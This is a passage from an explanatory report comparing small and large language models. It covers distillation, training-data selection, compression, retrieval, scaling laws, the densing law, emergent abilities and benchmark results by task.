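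A student might give "cup" a score of 4, "mug" 0 and "shoe" 2. Its ordinary loss is 0.14, the same as the teacher's, because both give "cup" a probability of 0.87. But in a sentence about pouring tea, the student makes "shoe" more likely than "mug". The second part of the loss penalizes this mistake. At a temperature of 4, it comes to 0.06, or 0.97 after multiplying by 16. A student trained only on text would need many sentences about mugs to correct the same mistake.

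### Three kinds of lesson

The student in this example learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every word in the vocabulary at each token. This gives the student a lot of information, but the developer needs access to those probabilities, and the method is simplest if both models split text into the same tokens.

A student can also learn from answers the teacher has written. The developer trains the student on these answers, often including the teacher's reasoning, as if they were ordinary text. This works even if the teacher is available only through a paid service. The student gets less information per token, because the text shows which word the teacher produced but not the probabilities it assigned to other words.

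Both methods have the drawback that the student practises only on text that someone else wrote. Once it makes a mistake of its own, it has to continue from a situation its lessons never covered. So developers increasingly let the student write its own attempt and have the teacher grade every token. A common grade is

log q(token) − log p(token)

where q is the probability the student gave the token it wrote and p is the probability the teacher would have given it. If the student gave a word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.02, the penalty is 3.2. If the teacher would have given it 0.5 as well, there is no penalty. Reinforcement learning, in contrast, typically gives one reward for the whole attempt, so a student that writes a thousand tokens gets one number to learn from instead of a thousand.

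Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reviews which models use which method. The table includes some from 2025 for comparison.

| The student learns from | Models | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's probabilities | Gemma 3, probably Gemma 4 | A larger model |
| The teacher's written answers | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | A larger model |
| Grades on its own attempts | The smaller Qwen3 models | A larger model |
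| Grades on its own attempts | DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron 3 Ultra | Several specialists, usually the same size as the student |
| Grades on its own attempts | GLM-5 | An earlier version of the same model |
| Grades on its own attempts | Composer 2.5 | The same model with a hint in its prompt |

Most of the 2026 models that use grading learn from teachers that are better at particular subjects but no larger than the student. A laboratory trains separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other subjects from one starting model, then combines their skills in a single student. So a leading model's use of distillation isn't evidence that a small model matched a large one. Qwen3 is a better example, because its small models learned from larger ones. According to Hugging Face, this took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning and gave better results.

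Training on even a small number of written answers can have a large effect. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, trained a model on fewer than 920 examples and found that it reasoned notably better than before. It also did better than versions trained only with reinforcement learning. The distilled model used more logical connectives, tried more than one approach and checked its progress more often. It can't have learned much mathematics from so few examples. More likely, it learned to use knowledge it already had, which would mean that this kind of distillation works only if the student model's original training was good enough.

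### Choosing and writing the text

Microsoft's Phi models are the usual example of making a small model more capable by improving its training text. For the first, in 2023, Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 code samples for educational value, then trained a simple classifier on the ratings and used it to filter a much larger collection. They also had GPT-3.5 write textbooks and exercises. The model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 7 billion tokens, but it could write short Python programs about as well as some much larger models.

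*Logical Structure as Knowledge* (2025) cites the Phi models to support the claim that a model's potential for reasoning depends less on the volume of training text than on how much logical content it contains. This would explain why a small model gains from careful selection of training data. Ordinary web pages are repetitive and include many details useful only for predicting similar pages, and a small model has few parameters to spare for them.

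Better training text also helps larger models. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a 2024 study which found that, with higher-quality data, a fixed training budget is best spent on a larger model with fewer tokens per parameter. Careful data selection lets a small model match an older large one, but it may not close the gap with a large model trained on the same text.

Training a small model on synthetic text, which another model writes for this purpose, is often a form of distillation. When GPT-3.5 writes a textbook for a small model, the small model learns from GPT-3.5's written output. The small model therefore needs the larger one for training, though it can run without it afterward.

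Training text that resembles a test too closely can also make a small model look better than it is. Developers usually check for this by searching the training text for long word sequences that also appear in the test. *CleanScore* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which reworded or translated test questions evaded such a search. In that study, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the reworded questions matched far larger models. A language model that writes exercises in the style of a famous test could produce the same effect without anyone intending it.

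### Pruning and quantization

A developer can make a small model by cutting down a large one instead of training from scratch. Pruning removes the neurons, attention heads or whole layers that seem to matter least, based on how much the model's outputs change without them. The pruned model then needs more training to recover lost performance, often by learning to match the original's outputs.

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tested whether compressed models do more per parameter than their originals. They compared two small Llama 3.2 models and a 4-billion-parameter Nvidia model with Llama 3.1 8B, from which developers had made all three by pruning and distillation. They also compared two Gemma 2 models with the larger Gemma 2 model from which they were distilled. Only one of the five, Gemma 2 9B, did more per parameter than its original. This is surprising, because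 removing a model's least useful parts should leave parts that are more useful on average. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had too little training after compression. Compressed models may still be useful on devices such as phones, where a smaller model can be worth some loss of ability.

Quantization keeps every parameter but stores each one less precisely. Models usually store parameters as 16-bit numbers. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so if those are spaced evenly from −1 to 1, 0.37 is stored as 0.33. Real systems reduce such errors by giving each small group of parameters its own range. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, the same as a 17.5-billion-parameter model at 16 bits.

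Most of this precision may be unnecessary. In experiments with invented facts, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and that using 8 bits for each parameter instead of 16 did not lower this figure, but at 4 bits it fell to about 0.7. Quantization reduces the memory a model takes up but not its number of neurons or connections, so results from quantization don't show whether a model with fewer of them could do the same work.

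### Looking things up and reasoning for longer

A model that can search a collection of documents has less need to memorise them. In 2021, DeepMind's RETRO searched a database of 2 trillion tokens for passages similar to the text it was continuing. It predicted text about as well as GPT-3 with roughly a twenty-fifth of the parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues described retrieval as equivalent to training on about ten times as much text.

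Retrieval lets a model look up the kind of knowledge that is hardest to compress instead of storing it. Li points out that if a university could have been founded in any of about 500 years, any model needs about 9 bits to record the year. At 2 bits per parameter, one date takes four or five parameters. A database can store the same date far more efficiently, and the date can be corrected without retraining the model. The model still has to recognise when it needs to look something up, search for the right thing and understand what it finds. A smaller model with retrieval may match a larger one, but part of its performance comes from the database.

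Small models can also make up for their size by writing more before they answer. A model with 8 billion parameters can write almost nine tokens for the price of one from a 70-billion-parameter model, ignoring the extra cost of attention in long texts. It can use them to work through a problem in smaller steps, so that each step is one it can manage, or to try the whole problem several times. If it solves a certain kind of problem 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

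1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

Making many attempts at a problem is only useful if something can pick out the successful one, such as a proof checker or a set of tests for a program. For an essay or a medical opinion, there may be nothing to check the attempts against. Attempts by the same model also tend to share mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller than it would be if the attempts were independent.

Extra reasoning seems to help much less with remembering facts. In general, a model that never learned when a university was founded can't work it out by reasoning for longer. Li's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's parameter count, based on its recall of facts, was initially 2.2 times as high when the model could reason first. Benjamin and Lawrence's corrections reduced the factor to 1.2. Grok 4.20 was an exception, with a factor of 3.9 even after the corrections.

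### The densing law

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, tried to measure how quickly all these improvements add up. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective size / actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to get the same score. Its density is its effective size divided by its actual size, so a 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

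To find the effective size, the researchers first trained small reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a formula like Chinchilla's to their losses. They measured loss only on the answers to test questions, including reasoning steps that GPT-4o had written. The reference models were too small to score much above chance, so they used stronger models to fit an S-shaped curve relating loss to test scores. They could then work backwards from any model's score to its loss, and from that loss to the size a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to match it.

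They applied this to 29 open models and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1, while the best models of late 2024 reached about 3. The highest density so far followed

ln(density) = 0.0073 × days + constant

which means it doubled every 95 days (0.693/0.0073). For example, the 2.4-billion-parameter MiniCPM matched Mistral 7B four months after Mistral's release with 35% of its parameters. The law would predict about 40%. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* gives a slightly slower rate for the period up to April 2025, with a doubling every 3.5 months.

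Density can rise simply because developers train small models for longer, which is one reason not to read this trend as the rate at which large models become unnecessary. The reference model is always trained on 1 trillion tokens, while Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion. By the Chinchilla formula, a model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need 82 billion parameters to match an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion, so the smaller model's density would be 10 without any improvement in data or design. With the corrected constants, it would be 2.9, about the highest density Xiao and colleagues measured. They attribute much of the trend to larger training datasets. Benjamin and Lawrence ask why the law uses parameters instead of compute, since it might just reflect developers using more and more compute to train small models.

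The reference scale is also uncertain. Its largest model has 800 million parameters, but the researchers use the scale to assign effective sizes of many billions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling laws hard to reproduce, and unreliable when derived from small models. Xiao and colleagues did correctly predict the scores of two models with tens of billions of parameters from their losses, but this supports only the second step of the method, not the first. For a mixture of experts, the result also depends on whether one counts total or active parameters. Kimi K3's density would be 27 times higher by active parameters.

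The trend line looks more regular than the underlying data because it follows only the models that set a new record. Records can't fall, so some of the close fit is guaranteed. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers tune their models to popular tests and that some training data contains material similar to the test questions, both of which would raise the measured density of newer models.

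A popular illustration of the law implies much slower progress than the law itself. Li quotes the claim that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter one from 2023. That is a tenfold reduction in size in about three years, or a doubling of density every 11 months. At the law's rate of one doubling every 3.5 months, the reduction would have been more than a thousandfold, and a model with about 60 million parameters would have matched the 2023 model.

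Factual recall doesn't follow the densing law. If effective size had doubled every 3.5 months, the share of Li's questions that a model of fixed size could answer should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models released from 2023 to 2026, it rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Benjamin and Lawrence tested this result in several ways, and it held up. But they disagree with Li's claim to have falsified the law, because Xiao and colleagues never meant it to cover obscure facts. Over the same period, models of a given size did get much better at general knowledge and programming tests.

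## The case that large scale is still necessary

Some researchers take the lack of progress on obscure facts as a sign that there is a limit to how much better training can fit into a small model. The wider case for scale is older than that evidence. "Scale" in these arguments can mean more parameters, more training text or more training compute, and an argument for one doesn't always support the others.

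### From the bitter lesson to scaling laws

Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have proved the most effective. Chess programs that searched huge numbers of positions beat programs built on how experts think about the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed methods based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton argues that building in human knowledge helps at first but later holds a field back, because computation keeps getting cheaper.

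Sutton's essay is about computation, though people often quote it in favour of ever larger models. Training a small model on much more text, or letting it reason for longer before it answers, also uses more computation, so his lesson supports those approaches too.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), from OpenAI, measured what each kind of scale contributes. The researchers trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Loss fell as a power of the parameter count N, the training tokens D and the training compute C, as long as nothing else was the bottleneck:

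L ∝ N^(−0.076)  L ∝ D^(−0.095)  L ∝ C^(−0.050)

Loss fell by 16% with ten times the parameters, by 20% with ten times the text, and by 11% with ten times the compute when that compute was split optimally between model size and text. A model's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, had little effect by comparison. Larger models also needed less text to reach a given loss, so the paper recommended spending most of any extra compute on model size.

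Hoffmann and colleagues later found that this advice put too much weight on size, but their own formula still includes a penalty for having few parameters, which no amount of training text can remove. Neither formula shows what a small model lacks, but the argument from memory is more specific.

### How many facts a parameter can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, arrived at their figure of 2 bits per parameter by inventing the facts that the models had to learn, because nobody knows how much information a real web page contains or how much of it a model could guess. They generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, choosing each person's gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random. Choosing one of 300 universities takes log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The attributes together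 come to 47.6 bits per person.

They then looked at the model's loss on only the words that state the facts. For one fact, this amounts to

bits stored = bits in the fact − log₂(1/p)

where p is the probability the model gives the right answer. A model that has learned nothing about someone's university gives the right one a probability of 1/300 and stores 0 bits. At a probability of 1/2 it stores 7.2 bits, and at 1 it stores all 8.2. Adding this up over everyone, along with a few bits for each name, and dividing by the number of parameters gives the model's capacity.

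Models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored at least 2 bits per parameter at their peak, and none exceeded 2.3. Changing the depth or width made no difference, nor did removing all the feed-forward networks. A mixture of experts that used 8.8% of its parameters for each token stored only 1.3 times less per parameter than a dense model. Capacity therefore scales with the total parameter count, as factual recall did in Li's tests of real models.

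A model had to see each fact 1,000 times in training, though in different wording, to store 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, it stored about 1 bit per parameter. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues estimated a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, partly by training models on random strings, which the models could only memorise. The 2-bit figure is for knowledge that a model can also use to answer questions. The table shows what each figure allows.

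| Parameters | At 1 bit each | At 2 bits each | At 3.6 bits each | Biographies at 2 bits, without names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 billion bits | 2 billion | 3.6 billion | 42 million |
| 8 billion | 8 billion bits | 16 billion | 29 billion | 340 million |
| 70 billion | 70 billion bits | 140 billion | 252 billion | 2.9 billion |

At these capacities, even small models could store a surprising amount of knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in 7 billion parameters. But Li also cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database that covers more than 100 million things.

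Models also waste capacity on the useless text in real training data. When seven out of eight training tokens were useless, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored one-twentieth as much about useful facts they had seen 100 times. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model would hold about 8 million of the imaginary biographies. When the models had seen the facts 1,000 times, the amount stored fell only 1.3-fold, so useless text mainly crowds out rare facts. Part of the loss comes from the data rather than the size of the model, since marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, cut it from 20-fold to twofold.

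Size can also partly make up for rarity. In a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues that Li cites, models with 7 billion parameters learned facts from text considerably more effectively than models with 1 billion. This evidence makes a strong case for large models when they have to recall obscure facts unaided. The case is much weaker when a small model can search a database, and it has little bearing on skills such as translation or programming, which no one has measured in bits.

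### What a teacher costs

Small models can gain a great deal by learning from larger ones, but someone has to build the larger ones first. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, studied when this is worthwhile. The researchers trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss from the student's size, the amount of text it learns from, and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size and training text mattered only through their effect on its loss, so in principle a teacher doesn't have to be large, as long as it predicts text well.

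Distilling from a better teacher lowered the student's loss only until the teacher was too far ahead, after which the loss rose again. When the student had enough text and compute, distillation could not bring its loss below what ordinary training would reach. These results limit the hope, encouraged by Huang and colleagues' experiments, that a different kind of training could fit much more into a small model. But they apply only to average loss, and to students that learn from the teacher's probabilities.

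Busbridge and colleagues concluded that if a developer has to train a teacher for only one student, ordinary training usually works better than distillation. If the teacher already exists or will serve many students, distillation works better up to a certain amount of student compute, which rises with the student's size.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter teacher, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens like Chinchilla, teaches an 8-billion-parameter student on 1 trillion tokens. Training the teacher takes 5.9 × 10²³ operations, running it on the student's text takes 1.4 × 10²³, and training the student takes only 0.5 × 10²³. The table shows how much text the student could have trained on without a teacher for the same total compute. The last column uses the corrected Chinchilla constants to estimate how much the extra text would lower the student's loss. Using the teacher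 is the better use of compute only if it lowers the loss by more than that.

| Arrangement | Operations per student | Tokens for the same compute | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher trained for one student | 7.8 × 10²³ | 16.2 trillion | 0.05 |
| Teacher already exists | 1.9 × 10²³ | 3.9 trillion | 0.03 |
| Ten students share a new teacher and its saved outputs | 1.2 × 10²³ | 2.5 trillion | 0.02 |

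The best reply to the argument that small models depend on large ones is that the field as a whole needs large models, but not every user does. Better students depend on someone continuing to train better teachers. A company that sells a large model has already paid for it, and each further student costs little. A hospital that installs the 8-billion-parameter student has only a small model to run and examine, even though making it required a large one.

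### Copying style and copying ability

Training a small model on a larger model's answers doesn't necessarily give it the larger model's abilities. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) further trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and reasoning, the imitation models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the imitation data covered well. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters often didn't check the facts.

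"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" found that training models on more of ChatGPT's answers helped little, while starting from a larger and better base model helped a lot. The paper concluded that developers should focus on improving base models. However, it studied brief training on top of weak models, so it doesn't show that distillation fails when it is a large part of training. Imitation also worked for narrow tasks. A model trained on ChatGPT's answers to one type of factual question got better at answering that type.

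*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that models with up to about 3 billion parameters often learned less from a strong teacher model's long chains of written reasoning than from shorter chains or those of a weaker teacher. The paper calls this the learnability gap. Training on a mix of long and short examples raised one 3-billion-parameter model's scores on two sets of mathematics problems by more than eight points compared with training on long examples alone.

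Letting student models practise on their own attempts has narrowed the gap further. In the Qwen3 technical report, from 2025, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on its teachers' written answers scored 55% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students. Reinforcement learning raised this to 68%, and having a teacher grade the model's own attempts raised it to 74%. The finished 4-billion-parameter model also scored 74%, but the 1.7-billion model scored 48% and the 0.6-billion model 11%. So models of a few billion parameters can learn long reasoning from a larger model, but the smallest still can't learn much of it.

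The Chinese company DeepSeek provided some of the clearest evidence that the teacher matters. In early 2025 it tried two ways of teaching a 32-billion-parameter model to reason. The model scored 47% on the same AIME after large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher, and 73% after training on answers from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and scored 80% itself. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was economical but that going beyond the current frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Distillation can bring a student close to its teacher, but the first model to reach a new level has no better model to learn from. Many of the 2026 models learned from specialists no larger than themselves, which is a partial exception, but each specialist still had to acquire its skill some other way.

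### Abilities that appear at a threshold

If some abilities don't exist below a certain scale, no amount of careful training would give them to a small model. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted it. GPT-3 models could barely add three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores jumped. For Google's LaMDA models, the jump came at 68 billion. The paper listed dozens of such cases.

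*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
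| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

If accuracy per token rises steadily with scale, the score for complete answers stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs quickly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, its score improved smoothly with size. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They made image models seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a similar rule.

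All-or-nothing scoring explains much of the suddenness with which abilities appear as models grow, but giving partial credit doesn't make small models more useful. Someone who needs a correct sum can't use an answer with only four of its five digits right. The smooth curve that partial credit produces makes it easier to predict when an ability will become useful, but a small model may still fall short of that point.

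Later work suggests that the threshold is often a level of loss rather than a model size. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters for a 2024 paper, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. On some tests, including school mathematics, all three stayed near chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The same pattern appeared with scores that gave partial credit, so the scoring rule can't be the whole explanation. A smaller model that reached the same loss by training on more text did about as well as a larger one.

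The model size needed for an ability also falls as training methods improve. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 solves 84% of a standard set of competition mathematics problems, which are far harder than the three-digit addition that once seemed to require 13 billion parameters. An ability can also be partly present before it is visible, as planning was in Hanna and Ameisen's middle-sized models. So emergence is a reasonable argument that some abilities need a certain scale under a given training method, but a poor argument that they need a particular number of parameters whatever the training method.

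### The pretraining record of 2026

The most recent argument for scale is based on results from the largest models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Base models are models at the end of pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. Pachocki argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other techniques make use of it. The post reports log-perplexity, the same average of −log p as the loss used here, measured on code from OpenAI's own systems that the models had not trained on.

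overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the correct next token, and 0.76 to 47%. The difference seems small, but it compounds. Over 100 tokens, the better model gives the correct text a probability about 3 million times higher.

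In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining-loss record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the record as evidence that pretraining still has room to improve. In early December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper, published a curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that shows loss also falling over time for Anthropic's models.

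The shape of OpenAI's curve is open to doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. If the newer models split the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so some early progress could be missing from the curve. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that the test set is small. But the blog's author, Zvi Mowshowitz, doubts that this explains a change as large as the one in 2026.

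### More scale or better methods

The published chart plots loss against date, so it doesn't show why loss fell. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute instead. That chart would show whether OpenAI had only used more compute, in which case the newer models would lie on the old curve, or had improved its methods, in which case they would lie below it. Even then, the chart would not separate the effect of more parameters from the effect of more training text, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of its models.

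The scaling law from 2020 implies that the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken roughly 11 times the parameters, 7 times the text or 37 times the compute without better methods. These figures are probably too low, because the law assumes that loss can fall all the way to zero. The law also comes from small models trained on web pages, not code.

On LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) criticises METR for leaving out a simple explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply that research and use the computing power that had built up in the meantime. The amounts make this plausible. From a loss of 0.9, nine months at the new rate would take about 16 times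 the compute under the 2020 law. Epoch AI has estimated that compute for frontier models grows four to five times a year, so two years of missed growth would be a factor of 16 to 25. The explanation combines scale with better methods, and gw presents it as the default, not as an established fact.

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. GPT-5.5 later reached a loss similar to GPT-4.5's. This suggests that OpenAI could lower its loss by building a bigger model before it found other ways to do so. It also suggests that most of the progress in its other models from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining.

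Better methods can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model, but more compute can still improve the result. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the start-up matched the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the training compute, at a cost of about half a million dollars. When Magic used ten times as much compute with the same methods, its loss on unseen code fell from 0.202 to 0.194 bits per byte, lower than that of any open model it compared. Using less compute also doesn't have to mean using fewer parameters, and Magic describes the work as progress towards models with a trillion of them.

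Much of the improvement in efficiency comes from better training text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of publicly known training recipes and public text collections from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better text reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text helps small models most.

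But they warn against concluding that model design matters less, because they think its main contribution was to make larger training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits. Experiments with small models can't measure that contribution. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, makes a similar point about methods that help little or even do harm in small training runs but become more valuable in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, mixtures of experts save 10% of the effort in a small run and make a large one four times as efficient. If many methods are like this, better methods and more compute complement each other, and research on small models will miss some of the best ideas.

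### How much of a model's ability comes from pretraining

Loss also misses much of what makes current models good. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later model that reasons before answering. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. This is evidence against the need for more parameters or pretraining text, but not against the need for more compute, because reinforcement learning takes compute too.

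General capability indexes also show no acceleration to match the one in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. A model with much lower loss might therefore not score much higher on an index if it gains less from extra reasoning.

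In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to separate progress due to lower pretraining loss from other progress in 19 open-weight reasoning models. The models have 8 billion to a trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text that none of them had seen, corrected for differences in tokenization, and used the loss and release date to predict the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Loss and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. So about half of the progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) would have happened without any improvement in pretraining loss.

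A small model can get that half of the improvement without getting larger, by using newer post-training methods and reasoning for longer. The other half depends on lowering the loss, which a developer can do with more parameters, more text or better methods. Among models released at the same time, those with lower loss still scored higher, so a company that wants the best model has good reason to keep scaling even as small models catch up with last year's large ones.

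## Results of small and large models on the same language tasks

How well small models perform compared with large ones depends mostly on the task. They match or beat much larger models on narrow tasks they were trained for, and come fairly close on tests of reasoning. They fall far behind at recalling obscure facts and working through very long texts. Many published comparisons overstate the small model's relative performance because the large model is old or only the small one was trained for the task.

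### Early claims that small models had caught up

In 2019, Victor Sanh and colleagues at Hugging Face distilled the 110-million-parameter version of Google's BERT into the 66-million-parameter DistilBERT. On GLUE, a set of tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, DistilBERT averaged 77.0 and BERT 79.5. BERT was then a year old, and newer models had outperformed it.

In 2020, Timo Schick and Hinrich Schütze compared a 223-million-parameter model with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, using 32 labelled examples of each task. The small model scored 75.4 and GPT-3 scored 71.8. But Schick and Schütze trained the small model on the examples and on unlabelled text from the same tasks, while GPT-3 only had the examples in its prompt. An 11-billion-parameter model trained on all the available examples scored 89.3.

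In *Distilling Step-by-Step* (2023), Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues had Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM write reasons for its answers, then trained a 770-million-parameter model to produce both. On a test of whether one statement follows from another, the smaller model beat PaLM after training on 80% of the available examples, though PaLM had seen only a few examples in its prompt.

The model size needed to reach a given score has also fallen. Scientific American, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion by 2024. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which is that size, scores 69%, according to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), which puts its overall performance level with GPT-3.5's. By then GPT-3.5 was an old model, and GPT-4 had scored 86% on MMLU a year earlier.

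### Recent results by task

The table gives one comparison for each kind of task that has comparable scores. All scores are out of 100, but each row uses a different test.

| Task | Smaller model | Larger model | Smaller model's result | Was the larger model current? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names of people, products and so on | GLiNER-L, 0.3 billion: 61 | ChatGPT, size undisclosed: 48 | Ahead | No, GPT-4 was out |
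| Translation, 275 languages | OMT-LLaMA, 8 billion: 37 | GPT-OSS, 120 billion: 35 | Slightly ahead | Seven months old |
| Graduate-level science questions | Qwen3.5, 9 billion: 82 | GPT-5.5, size undisclosed: 93.5 | Behind | Yes |
| Obscure facts without search | Gemma 3, 4 billion: 4 | Gemini 2.0 Pro, size undisclosed: 44 | Far behind | Yes |
| Finding details in very long texts | Gemma 4 E4B, 8 billion: 25 | Gemma 4, 31 billion: 66 | Far behind | Yes |
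| Customer service with software tools | Gemma 4 E4B, 8 billion: 42 | Gemma 4, 31 billion: 77 | Far behind | Yes |

### Grammar and fluency

Language models can write grammatical English with surprisingly few parameters. For *TinyStories* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a large collection of short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old knows. After training on these stories, models with fewer than 10 million parameters could write several paragraphs of fluent, nearly faultless English. Models with 125 million parameters trained on ordinary text rarely stayed coherent beyond a few words.

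GPT-4 graded the stories as a teacher would, with separate marks for grammar, creativity and consistency with the story's opening. Grammar stopped improving at a smaller model size than creativity and consistency did, so even in stories for toddlers, keeping track of the plot took more parameters than forming sentences. The models' knowledge was also limited to things a toddler would know about.

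The annual BabyLM competition uses more varied text but limits each model to at most 100 million words, roughly what a child hears while learning to speak, or 10 million in a harder track. One of the tests, BLiMP, checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entrants did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The organisers' own baselines had between about 31 and 120 million parameters.

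The entrants did not match Llama at much else. After fine-tuning on GLUE tasks, they still scored below both Llama and people. On a test of basic world knowledge, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Charpentier and colleagues had hoped to replace fine-tuning with prompts, but found that models trained on so little text could not reliably learn from examples in a prompt. They cite earlier work showing that induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in a text, form only after a model has been trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

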